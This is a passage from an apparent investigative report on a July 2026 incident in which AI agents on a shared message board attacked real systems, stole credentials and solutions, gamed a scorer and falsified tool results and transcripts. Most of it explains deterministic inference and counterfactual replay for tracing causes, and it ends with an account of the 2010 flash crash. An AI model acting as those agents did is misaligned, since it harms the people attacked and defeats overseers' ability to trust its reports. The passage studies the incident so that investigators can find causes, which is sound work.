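In July, Mythos 5 attacked real people while calling them simulated, which makes attacks in a simulation harder to dismiss. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should count misconduct as important evidence even when a model writes that nothing around it is real. The argument is strong for Mythos 5, because its claim was false in July, but weaker for Astra, which correctly said that its tool results were fake.

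AISI has also tested agents on Zero Energy, a network of working machines with no internet connection. Commands really run on this range, so there are no invented results for an agent to detect. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. But a configuration error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out that the range has no real users or human defenders. Without internet access, the agents also had no outsiders to attack. To reproduce the July contact between agents, AISI would have to run several agents on such a network and add a working stand-in for GitHub, where one agent could leave accounts and messages for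 the next.

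## Making a model give the same output twice

AISI could start every simulated run from the same summary, but the models still wrote something different each time. A laboratory that controls its own servers can now remove this variation for a single model, though this makes the model run more slowly, and exactly re-running a group of agents requires much more.

### One prompt, 1,000 times

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which describes an experiment on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The company sent the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the temperature set to zero so that the software always took the most probable next token. Each answer could run to 1,000 tokens. The model gave 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would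 have matched less than 8% of the time.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Thinking Machines Lab then replaced some of the kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), and all 1,000 answers were identical.

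The company measured the slowdown in a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU. Producing 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the normal software and 55 seconds with the first repeatable version. Improving one kernel brought the time down to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than normal.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Many models use BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078, so the software must round anything in between up or down. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with three numbers:

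(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1

In the first line, the small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up. In the second, each small number is added to the 1 separately and lost to rounding. With FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven digits, both orders give the same result in this example.

The order of addition can change because a server handles requests in batches, and kernels divide their work differently depending on the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a row of four numbers. If the row is alone, two processors share it, and the GPU computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four rows arrive together, each processor takes whole rows and adds the numbers in each from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The same row can therefore have a slightly different total depending on how busy the server is.

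Thinking Machines Lab argues that a model's output usually varies because the server batches the same request with different requests each time. It argues against the common explanation, that processors finish in an unpredictable order, because a GPU that repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time. A server that received the same requests in the same batches would also repeat its outputs, but neither a user nor an investigator re-running one agent from a large population can control what everyone else sends. Agents that share a server can therefore change one another's wording without exchanging messages or any other information.

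Other requests can have a larger effect in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that the other requests in a batch can influence which parts those are.

A rounding difference changes the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once the chosen word differs, the model is continuing a different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers a server produced one at a time with answers to the same prompts under load. Usually hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but most pairs matched at almost no positions after it.

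### Hardware and number format

Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero, including two trained to reason at length, on 12 setups that combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups, and the length of its answers had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens on average. Both standard deviations fell to zero with FP32.

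The accuracy figure is large partly because the test has few problems. Each is worth 3.3 points, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point. But the texts were no more stable on that set, where over 90% of the answers differed somewhere between setups with BF16, compared with 2.2% with FP32.

A model needs twice as much memory and time in FP32 as in BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation. This used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed. None of the four models had more than 8 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for the much larger models in the July incident.

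### Deterministic serving in 2026

Higher precision makes differences rarer. To eliminate them, the software has to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, as Thinking Machines Lab's replacement kernels did. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, now offer modes based on this idea.

A model can give the same output twice even at a temperature above zero. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains how to repeat random choices by supplying the same seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. A laboratory can therefore run an agent with many seeds to get varied behaviour and still repeat any run.

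vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page, describes its mode as a beta feature and lists the models on which its developers have tested it. vLLM at first required Nvidia's H- or B-series GPUs for this mode, but it now supports some older Nvidia GPUs and hardware from AMD and Intel.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested both programs more strictly in *Vosti*. They compared the scores a model gives to every possible next token and counted a match only if every bit agreed. In one test, they put the same prompt in different batches. In another, they had the model generate an answer, then fed that answer back as part of a prompt and compared the scores at each position. The table gives the number of matches. FA3 and Triton are alternative kernels for one part of the model's calculation, and Vosti is the program Qin and colleagues built.

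| Program and kernel | Llama 3.1 8B, different batches | Llama 3.1 8B, answer fed back | Gemma 3 4B, different batches | Gemma 3 4B, answer fed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FA3 | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 193 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| vLLM, Triton | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 242 of 296 | 192 of 384 |
| SGLang, FA3 | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 206 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| SGLang, Triton | 296 of 296 | 3 of 384 | 256 of 296 | 3 of 384 |
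| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 |

Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, so its failures there do not contradict vLLM's documentation. Qin and colleagues also note that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug, and tiny differences in the scores often leave the chosen token unchanged. The second test matters most for incidents, because an investigator has to feed the old transcript back to the model in this way to resume a recorded run. A mode that repeats a fresh run perfectly could still produce different output from the original after a recorded run resumes.

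Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens a second. Zhao and colleagues found that such kernels could reduce a server's output by up to 74%. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the time per token in SGLang's and vLLM's own repeatable modes. SGLang's took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long as normal, depending on the model and load, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long.

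All three teams were presenting faster alternatives, so they had some reason to pick workloads on which the existing modes do badly. Their alternatives show that much of the slowdown is avoidable. CoRun keeps the fast kernels and pads each batch to a fixed size while the model is generating text. Detent also keeps fast kernels but fixes in advance the few settings that would otherwise depend on the batch. Xin and colleagues report that Detent takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal when they tune it for the workload. If other teams confirm this on larger models, slowness will no longer be a strong objection.

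These guarantees hold only within one setup. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes to the hardware, kernel version, number format or number of GPUs sharing the model. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses changes in the number of GPUs, which can still alter the output after the effect of batch size is fixed. To re-execute an incident two years later, a laboratory would therefore need the model's weights, the same serving software and the same kind of GPUs.

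### How soon a long run diverges

Without a guarantee, even a very small chance of a changed token matters over a long run. Suppose each token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming out differently. The chance of at least one changed token is then given by the same formula as the chance that at least one agent starts a channel.

| Tokens written | Chance of at least one change |
|---|---|
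| 1,000 | about 1% |
| 10,000 | about 10% |
| 100,000 | about 63% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% |

Most of METR's transcripts contained many millions of tokens, though these included text that the agents read as well as text they wrote.

The assumed rate is probably much too low for ordinary servers. At that rate, about 99% of 1,000-token answers would match a given original, but in the Feynman experiment even the most common answer made up under 8% of the total. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that for one model, two runs of a coding agent at temperature zero diverged at a median of token 56. That would mean a chance of about 1 in 80 per token if every token carried the same risk, but the risk is concentrated where two tokens nearly tie.

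Only a method that removes the differences altogether, rather than reducing their rate, is likely to be enough. A million-token run would have an even chance of repeating exactly if the chance of a change were about 1 in 1.4 million per token. For an even chance that 1,200 such runs all repeat, one for each agent on the July message board, the chance of a change would have to be about 1 in 1.7 billion per token.

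A changed token often makes no difference to what the model does. When Xin and colleagues gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems under three levels of load, the wording changed on 790 but the final answer changed on only 33. A small change has more chances to matter when the model is running as an agent, because a different command can return a different result and change what the agent does next.

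### What a group of agents adds

A deterministic model repeats its output only if its input is the same, and an agent's input includes other agents' messages, tool results and clock readings. Switching to a slower serving mode could change the order in which messages arrive.

Setting the temperature to zero removes randomness from the choice of words, but it does not make a group of models produce the same conversation each time. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that separate runs of conversations between models still differed at temperature zero. For two of the models, they differed more than at some higher temperatures. The paper attributes this to slight differences in the conditions under which runs started, which interaction could preserve or amplify.

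One way to deal with these inputs is to record everything each agent received and supply it again at the same points. Investigators could then rerun the agents one at a time, since every message from the other agents would come from the record. This would check each transcript but would not show the group producing its messages again.

The other way is to run all the agents together in an environment that software controls completely. The software would have to advance a simulated clock, fix the order in which agents read and write on shared servers, and repeat every reset and shutdown at the same point. It would also have to replace outside websites with recordings or stand-ins. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a fixed list of recorded tool responses is not enough if the agent makes a different request. In an exact re-execution, the agents would make the same requests as before,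 so the first request without a recorded response would show that the attempt had failed.

Recording these inputs can add very little delay. In *Chronicle*'s small benchmark, which used simulated model calls, it added 23 microseconds to each call. But recording has to start before the incident. METR's estimated times were not accurate enough to reliably order actions seconds apart, so METR could not have re-executed the whole group from OpenAI's transcripts, even with a perfectly deterministic copy of the research model.

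### Is exactness worth the price?

Exact re-execution is most clearly useful to engineers. A fault that appears only at one batch size is hard to find if it disappears on the next attempt. When engineers can repeat the run exactly, they can stop just before the failure, inspect the program's state, and later confirm that a repair works on the same case.

Reproducing a model's output exactly can also help show that a log is authentic. *EigenAI* (2026), a company's description of its own service, proposes settling disputes about a model's output by running the request again and comparing the bits. Any difference is evidence of an error or tampering if normal runs always match; otherwise, someone has to decide how much difference to accept.

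At least 96 of the July transcripts contained false material, and this check would have caught only some kinds of falsification. Re-execution tests whether the model's text follows from its recorded inputs. It would not expose a false result that an agent had made a tool return, because the model really did read that result and the re-executed text would match the transcript. If an agent had instead changed the stored transcript afterwards, the model's later text would probably no longer follow from it, and investigators could see roughly where the change began. Investigators would also need access to the research model, which OpenAI had locked.

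An approximate check may be good enough. *IMMACULATE* (2026) calls exact reproduction infeasible and instead tests whether an output stays within an allowed numerical deviation. "Infeasible" is too strong for a laboratory using its own machines, as the 1,000 identical Feynman answers show, but it is reasonable for an outside auditor with different hardware. Karvonen and colleagues propose that the auditor run the model over the recorded text with the original seed and check which token it would have chosen at each point. In their tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to detect that a provider had used a heavily compressed version of the model. A passage that the model did not write should stand out in this check. A few changed words in a million-token transcript would be harder to detect, because up to 20,000 tokens could mismatch even without tampering.

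A laboratory deciding whether to run a similar evaluation again needs to know how often agents would attack someone, and repeating one run exactly doesn't show this. Yuan and colleagues recommend running a model many times with random sampling and reporting the results with error bars. When they averaged 64 runs of each AIME problem, the accuracy of the model with the 9-point standard deviation varied by about 0.4 points across six setups. The average was stable enough to use, even though the model's individual answers were no more repeatable.

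Repeatable serving can also reduce the number of runs a laboratory can do. Suppose it has enough computing time for 300 ordinary runs and sees no incident, which puts the upper bound on the incident rate at about 1%. If repeatable serving doubles the computing time per run, the laboratory can do only 150 runs, and the bound rises to 2%. With a 10% overhead, which is in the range that Xin and colleagues report, it can do about 273 runs, and the bound is 1.1%.

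For predicting whether an incident will happen again, money is better spent on many varied runs than on exact repetition, which is worth paying for only if it is cheap. With a single agent, a laboratory can use seeds to count incidents across many runs and then repeat exactly the few in which one occurred. Doing this for a group would also require the controlled clock, the fixed order of messages and the stand-ins for outside services, which would probably cost more to build than the slower kernels cost to run.

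## Restoring a recorded run and changing one thing

Running a setup many times shows how often it ends in an incident, but not which event caused the incident in a particular run. Investigators usually look for that event by reading the logs, and most research on the problem has tried to have language models read them instead. Counterfactual replay tests whether a suspected event caused the incident by restoring the run, changing one thing and replaying it.

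### Naming the cause from the log alone

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues asked models to read the logs of failed multi-agent runs and name the agent and the step responsible. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures on practical research questions. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 come from teams that software assembled automatically and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

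The correct answer for each failed run in Who&When is the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Nobody tested this by correcting the mistake and rerunning the task. Three experts instead spent about 84 hours reading the logs and agreeing on what would have happened. At first they were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels.

Published results are now much higher. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, had a model map which steps used the results of earlier ones, and identified the right agent in 72.3% of all 184 logs and the right step in 52.7%. With so few logs, the 95% confidence interval for the step is about 45% to 60%. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, found the right step in 55.2% of the automatically assembled teams' failures but 29.3%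 of Magentic-One's, or about 47% overall. Some of the progress comes from how the log is presented. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any evidence to the log, Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy on the automatically assembled teams rose from 20.6% to 48.4%.

Some of the remaining errors may lie in the labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 of the failures and considered the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids this problem by starting from successful runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers planted one error in each run and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. On 300 of these, Deng and colleagues identified the faulty step 80.3% of the time. The simplest method, which gives a model the whole log and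 asks for the answer, scored 17.9% on Who&When and 69.7% on Who&When Pro with the same model. A planted error is probably easier to spot than one an agent made itself.

A high score can also come from a pattern in the labels. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time on their customer-service runs. In most of these failures the agent had given up while the task was still possible, so the label marked the point where it stopped. Replay could confirm a step that made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures.

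Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished log cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. Reading is still the easiest way to decide which events to test, and at around 50% accuracy it is a useful start.

### The procedure and a worked example

A counterfactual replay has five steps:

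1. Choose the event to test, and decide in advance what counts as the outcome and how long to wait for it.
2. Load a checkpoint from just before the event. It must contain every agent's history and memory, the shared servers and files, and any messages still on their way.
3. Let some copies run on without a change.
4. In the other copies, change one message or action and then let the agents continue freely.
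5. Compare how often the outcome occurs in the two groups.

Investigators need the unedited copies because the original run happened only once and may have been a fluke. If they edit a message, run the system once and see no attack, they can't tell whether the edit prevented it or the agents would have behaved differently anyway.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent posts a message urging others to attack a server. The attack follows in 18 of 20 continuations with the message and in 7 of 20 without it. The difference is 90% − 35% = 55 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically move the result, is

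√(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 20) ≈ 0.126.

An approximate 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, is 30 to 80 points. Newcombe's method, which suits small samples better, gives 25 to 73. The message clearly made an attack more likely from this point, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either way would take about 120 continuations of each kind.

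The same numbers also give a range for the probability that the attack in the original run, where the message was present, would not have happened without it. Imagine 100 pairs of continuations that differ only in the message. The attack occurs 90 times with it and 35 times without it. The attack therefore happens only with the message in at least 55 pairs, and in at most 65, because there are only 65 pairs in which it doesn't happen without the message. That puts the probability between 55/90 and 65/90, or about 61% to 72%, before allowing for sampling error. "The message caused the attack" would be too strong a conclusion, since the agents often attacked without it.

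### Restoring the tools and the environment

The comparison assumes that investigators can restore the tools and environment as well as the agents. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool that saves every agent's state before each message so that a developer can go back, edit the message and continue from there. For an agent that browses the web, it saves the page address and the position on the page. It can't save the state of the website itself, so its designers settled for a "good enough" checkpoint. AGDebugger also can't take back an email an agent has sent.

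The container resets of July 2026 similarly rolled agents back but left their messages on the board. A replay that restored the agents but not the package server would create the same mismatch in every copy.

Errors in restoration can be hard to see. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a benchmark in which tools fail at random, and used a fixed program in place of a model so that any difference had to come from the restoration. Five restored copies of each state agreed with one another in all 24 cases. However, the copies differed from the uninterrupted run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position of the random-number generator. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that too, every copy matched the uninterrupted run. The final score was the same in every case, so checking only final results would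 have missed the problem. In another environment, copying the saved database back raised no error but had no effect, because the program was still using a version in memory.

Comparing rates requires only that events have the same chances in each copy, not that each copy repeat the original exactly, so slight numerical variation in a model's output is not an obstacle. Giving every copy the same random sequence could make the comparison less reliable, because 20 continuations might then share one unlucky series of tool failures and provide less evidence than 20 independent observations.

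The edit also has to fit the environment. Suppose an agent posts a password and another agent uses it to create an account. Deleting the post from the agents' histories while leaving the account in place would test how they behave in a situation that could not have arisen. To measure the full effect of the post, investigators have to restore the run to a point before the agent wrote it.

### Studies that edited failed runs

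*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used replay to label failures automatically. A model given the right answer wrote a small correction for the first step of a failed run, and the agents then redid everything after it. If the run still failed, the model instead corrected the next step of the original run. The first step whose correction led to success was labelled the decisive error. Together with failures made by planting errors in successful runs, this produced more than 2,000 labelled examples. A small model trained on these examples, given only the logs and not the right answer, found the decisive step in 37.3% of the Who&When failures from automatically assembled teams and 20.7% of those from Magentic-One.

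The published procedure tries each correction once, so luck can produce a false label. If an irrelevant correction has a 5% chance of being followed by success, the chance of at least one such success over 20 steps is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Because the procedure stops at the first success, these chance successes also bias the labels towards earlier steps.

DoVer divides a failed run into separate attempts at the task and has a model guess what went wrong in each. It then edits the coordinating agent's plan or instruction at the suspected point of failure and resumes from a checkpoint. It repeats each edit three times. Ma and colleagues could not use the published Who&When logs for this because messages alone don't contain enough information to restore the agents, so they ran the tasks again and saved the state at every step.

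The edited runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on the Magentic-One tasks from Who&When, 27.5% on a set of easier questions, and 49.0% on school mathematics problems with a different team of agents. Excluding the mathematics problems, Ma and colleagues tested 234 guesses about what had gone wrong. They classed 49 as validated (at least two of the three runs succeeded), 16 as partly validated and 46 as refuted. The other 123 were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't do what the edited message told them. In one case, the edit told an agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for doing so. Anyone who edits a message therefore has to check that the edit took effect before counting a failure as evidence against the guess.

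Ma and colleagues compared the edited runs with the original failures, not with unedited continuations, so the share of successes due to luck is unknown. Their data allow a rough estimate. When they collected new runs of 57 Who&When tasks that Magentic-One had failed before, five succeeded (9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 19%). If unedited continuations succeeded 9% of the time, about 2% of guesses would pass the two-out-of-three test by luck. At 19%, about 10% would. On these tasks, 16% of guesses passed, so most of the validated guesses are probably sound, but a comparison with unedited continuations would have given much firmer evidence.

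People using AGDebugger also found it difficult to repair a run. In a study at Microsoft, eight participants made 24 edits in half-hour sessions, and two participants got the agents to the right answer. Both had edited early messages. The tool's designers warn that a changed result after one edit may be due to chance, and suggest running the same edit several times.

*Causal Agent Replay* instead asks the same model to make the decision at a given step again, without supplying a correction. If the harmful outcome becomes much rarer, the run could still have gone well from there. Choosing again at an early step also leads to new choices at every later one, so an unimportant early step can seem to matter. The paper therefore looks for the latest step at which a new choice still makes a clear difference. So far it has tested the method only on small artificial cases with known causes.

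*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) also changes single steps, to find the smallest repair for a failed run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that when CausalFlow can't run the later steps, it predicts what would follow, and a prediction has the same weakness as reading the log. They surveyed recent methods and found no reported measurements of how closely a restored run matched the original.

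### Several causes, and edits that no agent would write

Removing one event at a time can miss a cause that has a substitute. Suppose two agents separately post working instructions for an attack, and either post is enough. The attack follows 90% of the time with both posts, 90% with either one removed, and 10% with both removed. Removing only one post therefore seems to have no effect. If the attack instead requires both events, removing either one prevents it, so each seems fully responsible.

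Testing combinations solves this but takes many runs. Ten suspicious messages, each either present or absent, make 1,024 combinations, and 20 continuations of each would take 20,480 runs. *Causal Agent Replay* samples some of the combinations to estimate each step's Shapley value, which is its average effect across all the combinations of other steps. In an artificial case where two bad steps caused a failure only when both were present, it gave them almost equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45.

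Real failures often have more than one repair. Ma and colleagues found that different edits could each make the same failed run succeed. Who&When handles this by attributing the failure to the earliest decisive error, which is a reasonable rule for scoring a benchmark but doesn't mean that later errors are harmless.

The wording of an edit also matters. If investigators replace a reckless message with a perfectly argued warning and the attack stops, they have learned that a good warning would have worked, but not that the original message was unusual or that any agent was likely to write the warning. AgenTracer's corrections have this weakness because they come from a model with access to the answer.

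| Change | What a fall in the attack rate would suggest |
|---|---|
| Delete the message | Sending it made the attack more likely |
| Replace it with a neutral message of the same length | Its content mattered, beyond the fact that something arrived |
| Keep the words but change the apparent sender | Agents responded to who had sent it |
| Have the same model write the message again | The sender could easily have written something less harmful |
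| Insert an ideal warning | A good intervention at that moment could have worked |

Changing the sender can have a large effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which presenting a wrong claim as text from a user, a tool or memory, instead of as the model's own thought, raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected it by 23 to 93 percentage points. The claim itself stayed identical. They also cite a study of repeated cooperation games in which invented records of past cooperation raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%. Both results suggest the board's contents could have strongly influenced the July agents, though neither experiment involved attacks or tools.

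### From a few agents to hundreds

In Who&When, exactly one agent acts at each step, so "just before step 57" describes the state of the whole team. DoVer also excludes logs from agents that work at the same time. The two runs in the AGDebugger study had 71 and 90 messages, while the July board held roughly 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents working in parallel.

A checkpoint of such a population has to capture all its parts in a consistent state. If the system saves one agent before it posts a message and another agent after it reads that message, the restored population contains an agent that has read a message nobody has sent. The simplest solution is to pause every agent and the server together, but a pause can make network connections time out and change what happens next.

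Larger populations take more computation to rerun. Twenty continuations with a message and 20 without would need 48,000 agents if each copy contained the 1,200 that used the board, and more if the test had to include agents that might discover the board. Those 40 continuations would still provide only 20 observations of each condition.

Long runs cost more and make effects harder to detect. In July, about 54 hours passed between the founder's first message and the first leak of private data. In that time, many later decisions could undo or reproduce the effect of one early edit. A laboratory could instead measure an outcome that comes sooner after the edit, such as whether agents start a joint project within an hour, and use another checkpoint to test whether joint projects lead to attacks. This is cheaper, but it can miss effects that take days to build up.

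Investigators can also restore a single agent and supply the other agents' messages from the record. Forty continuations then require running only that agent 40 times. This works for a short period, until the restored agent does something the others should have responded to, because the recorded messages still reflect what it did in the original run.

### Questions from July 2026 that replay could answer

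With suitable checkpoints, OpenAI could have tested several explanations of the incident that METR could only study through transcripts.

| Question | Point to restore | Change | Outcome to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did pressure from others overcome an agent's doubts? | Just before one agent received "GO" and a six-minute deadline | Remove the message, or only the deadline | Whether that agent ran the code |
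| Did belief in a second check on the scores drive the attack? | July 10, before agents found the Hugging Face credentials | Tell agents, correctly, that OpenAI's version had no such check | Whether a group attack began |
| How much did the organiser matter? | Just before the founder passed on its notes | Prevent the handover | How many agents joined shared projects |
| Would a large board have formed without its founder? | Just before the founder's first message | Stop the founder | Whether another large board appeared, and when |

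The test of the "GO" message is the most practical. It needs one agent's checkpoint, the recorded messages and a stand-in for Hugging Face's servers. It might show no effect even if social pressure mattered, because the agent had already read many other encouraging messages. Investigators could check for this by removing those messages too.

Removing one cause may not prevent an outcome if another could take its place. For example, a large board might have formed even if the founder had been stopped, because agents had already started another channel several hours earlier. Recording when a large board appeared in the rerun would show whether the founder made it possible or only made it form sooner.

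Telling agents that there was no second check would remove both a reason to study the scorer and a reason to steal solutions. To separate the two motives, OpenAI could give one set of copies an accurate description of the scorer and give another set the solutions, then see which change reduced attacks more.

Replay could not explain why so many agents stopped at about 01:30 on July 12 if something outside the restored system had ended their runs. Continuing from a checkpoint just before then could show only what the agents would have done if they had kept running. Replay also could not show how training had made the research model inclined to build message boards.

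All these tests would also require OpenAI to reactivate the internal research model. If GPT-5.6 Sol were used instead, it would have to continue from another model's unfinished reasoning, and the result might not show how either model would have behaved on its own.

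## The 2010 flash crash and its changing explanations

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour as automated trading programs and human traders reacted to one another. Investigators can't rerun that day's trading with one order removed, so they have had to explain this "flash crash" from records. Their explanations have changed as they examined different records.

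Prices had already been falling that day because of the European debt crisis. The sudden drop is widely thought to have begun in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. It describes a fall of 5 to 6% in a few minutes, which left the broad market 9 to 10% below its opening level. The times below come from the regulators, *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) and CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades.

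| Time on May 6, 2010 (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund manager's program starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts |
| About 2:42 | The E-mini begins an abrupt fall of nearly 5% |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture trade at one cent |
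| 2:55 | The E-mini is back at its level from before the crash |
| 3:00 | Most shares have largely recovered |

Accenture's shares had been trading at about $40, and at one point Apple's changed hands for almost $100,000 each. Dealers required to quote a price at all times could comply with "stub quotes", offers so far from the market price that the dealers never expected anyone to accept them. When the serious offers ran out, automatic orders traded against the stub quotes.

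### Why the reconstruction took months

CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), published twelve days after the crash, gave six working hypotheses and no settled cause. The regulators' staff called reconstructing a few hours of trading "an enormous undertaking". Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) quotes the SEC as saying it had analysed trades in more than 19 billion shares, along with the best prices on each exchange for over 7,800 securities for every millisecond of the day. The final report came out on September 30, nearly five months after the crash.

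Besides their size, the records were difficult to use because exchanges, brokers and other trading venues kept them in different formats, and staff had to collect and check them partly by hand. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that when such records are merged, investigators may be unable to match an order leaving a broker to the same order reaching an exchange if the two sources share no identifier for it or the identifier is too coarse.

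Timing was also a problem. Aldrich and colleagues found that as the crash developed, some trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 took longer and longer to reach the public data feed, up to 90 seconds. The E-mini's steep fall lasted only about three and a half minutes, so the feed could have badly misled both traders watching it at the time and anyone who later used it to work out the order of events.

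The New York Stock Exchange slows trading in a share when its price moves too fast. The preliminary report raised the possibility that these slowdowns may have worsened the crash by sending orders to venues with fewer buyers. CME Group made this argument about three companies, including Accenture and the manufacturer 3M. But by CME's times, 3M's shares reached their low at 2:45:47, before the first of the three slowdowns began at 2:45:52. The slowdown therefore cannot explain 3M's fall if the clocks behind those two times agreed to within five seconds.

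### The large sale and the fast traders

The regulators' final account centres on the sale that began at 2:32. The seller, later identified as the fund manager Waddell & Reed, wanted protection against a fall in share prices. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, values the contracts at over $4 billion. The seller's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the number the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

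That rule could create a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs can trade many times a second, bought some of the contracts and then resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the seller's program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived to hold the contracts.

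Waddell & Reed disputed that its sale was unusually large. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* quotes its statement that it accounted for only about 1% of the day's E-mini trading and that the market normally absorbs such sales easily. The regulators' preliminary figure was 9% of trading while the program was running, which is more relevant to a crash that lasted minutes. Still, according to the preliminary report, this trader and others had carried out sales of similar size before. The sale alone was therefore not enough to cause a crash. The final report also cited the nervous market that day as a cause, and Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit".

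Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) looked more closely at the fast traders in *The Flash Crash*, a separate paper with the same main title as Aldrich's. They used confidential records of E-mini trades from May 6 and the three days before, and classified 16 traders as high-frequency. In a 2014 revision, they wrote that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by taking the available offers before slower traders could. In the abstract of the version published in 2017, they reported a narrower finding, that the fast traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell.

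This finding counts against the idea that the fast programs suddenly malfunctioned or changed strategy. They may still have done harm, because behaviour that is tolerable in a calm market can speed up a fall when buyers are scarce. Someone who had tested each program on the previous three days might have seen nothing wrong.

According to Benefits Canada's *Did Order Stuffing Cause Flash Crash?*, the market-data firm Nanex argued that the regulators' report lacked detail and therefore missed the real causes. The title refers to the suspicion that traders flooded exchanges with orders they did not want filled, which can slow other traders down. Aldrich and colleagues offer some evidence against a simple version of this explanation. They compared May 6 with August 9, 2011, when CME handled more messages than ever before. Message rates on the two afternoons were similar, and the largest spike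 came on the 2011 day, which had no flash crash. Their comparison covers only futures, so it cannot rule out a flood of orders on a stock exchange.

### A new suspect after five years

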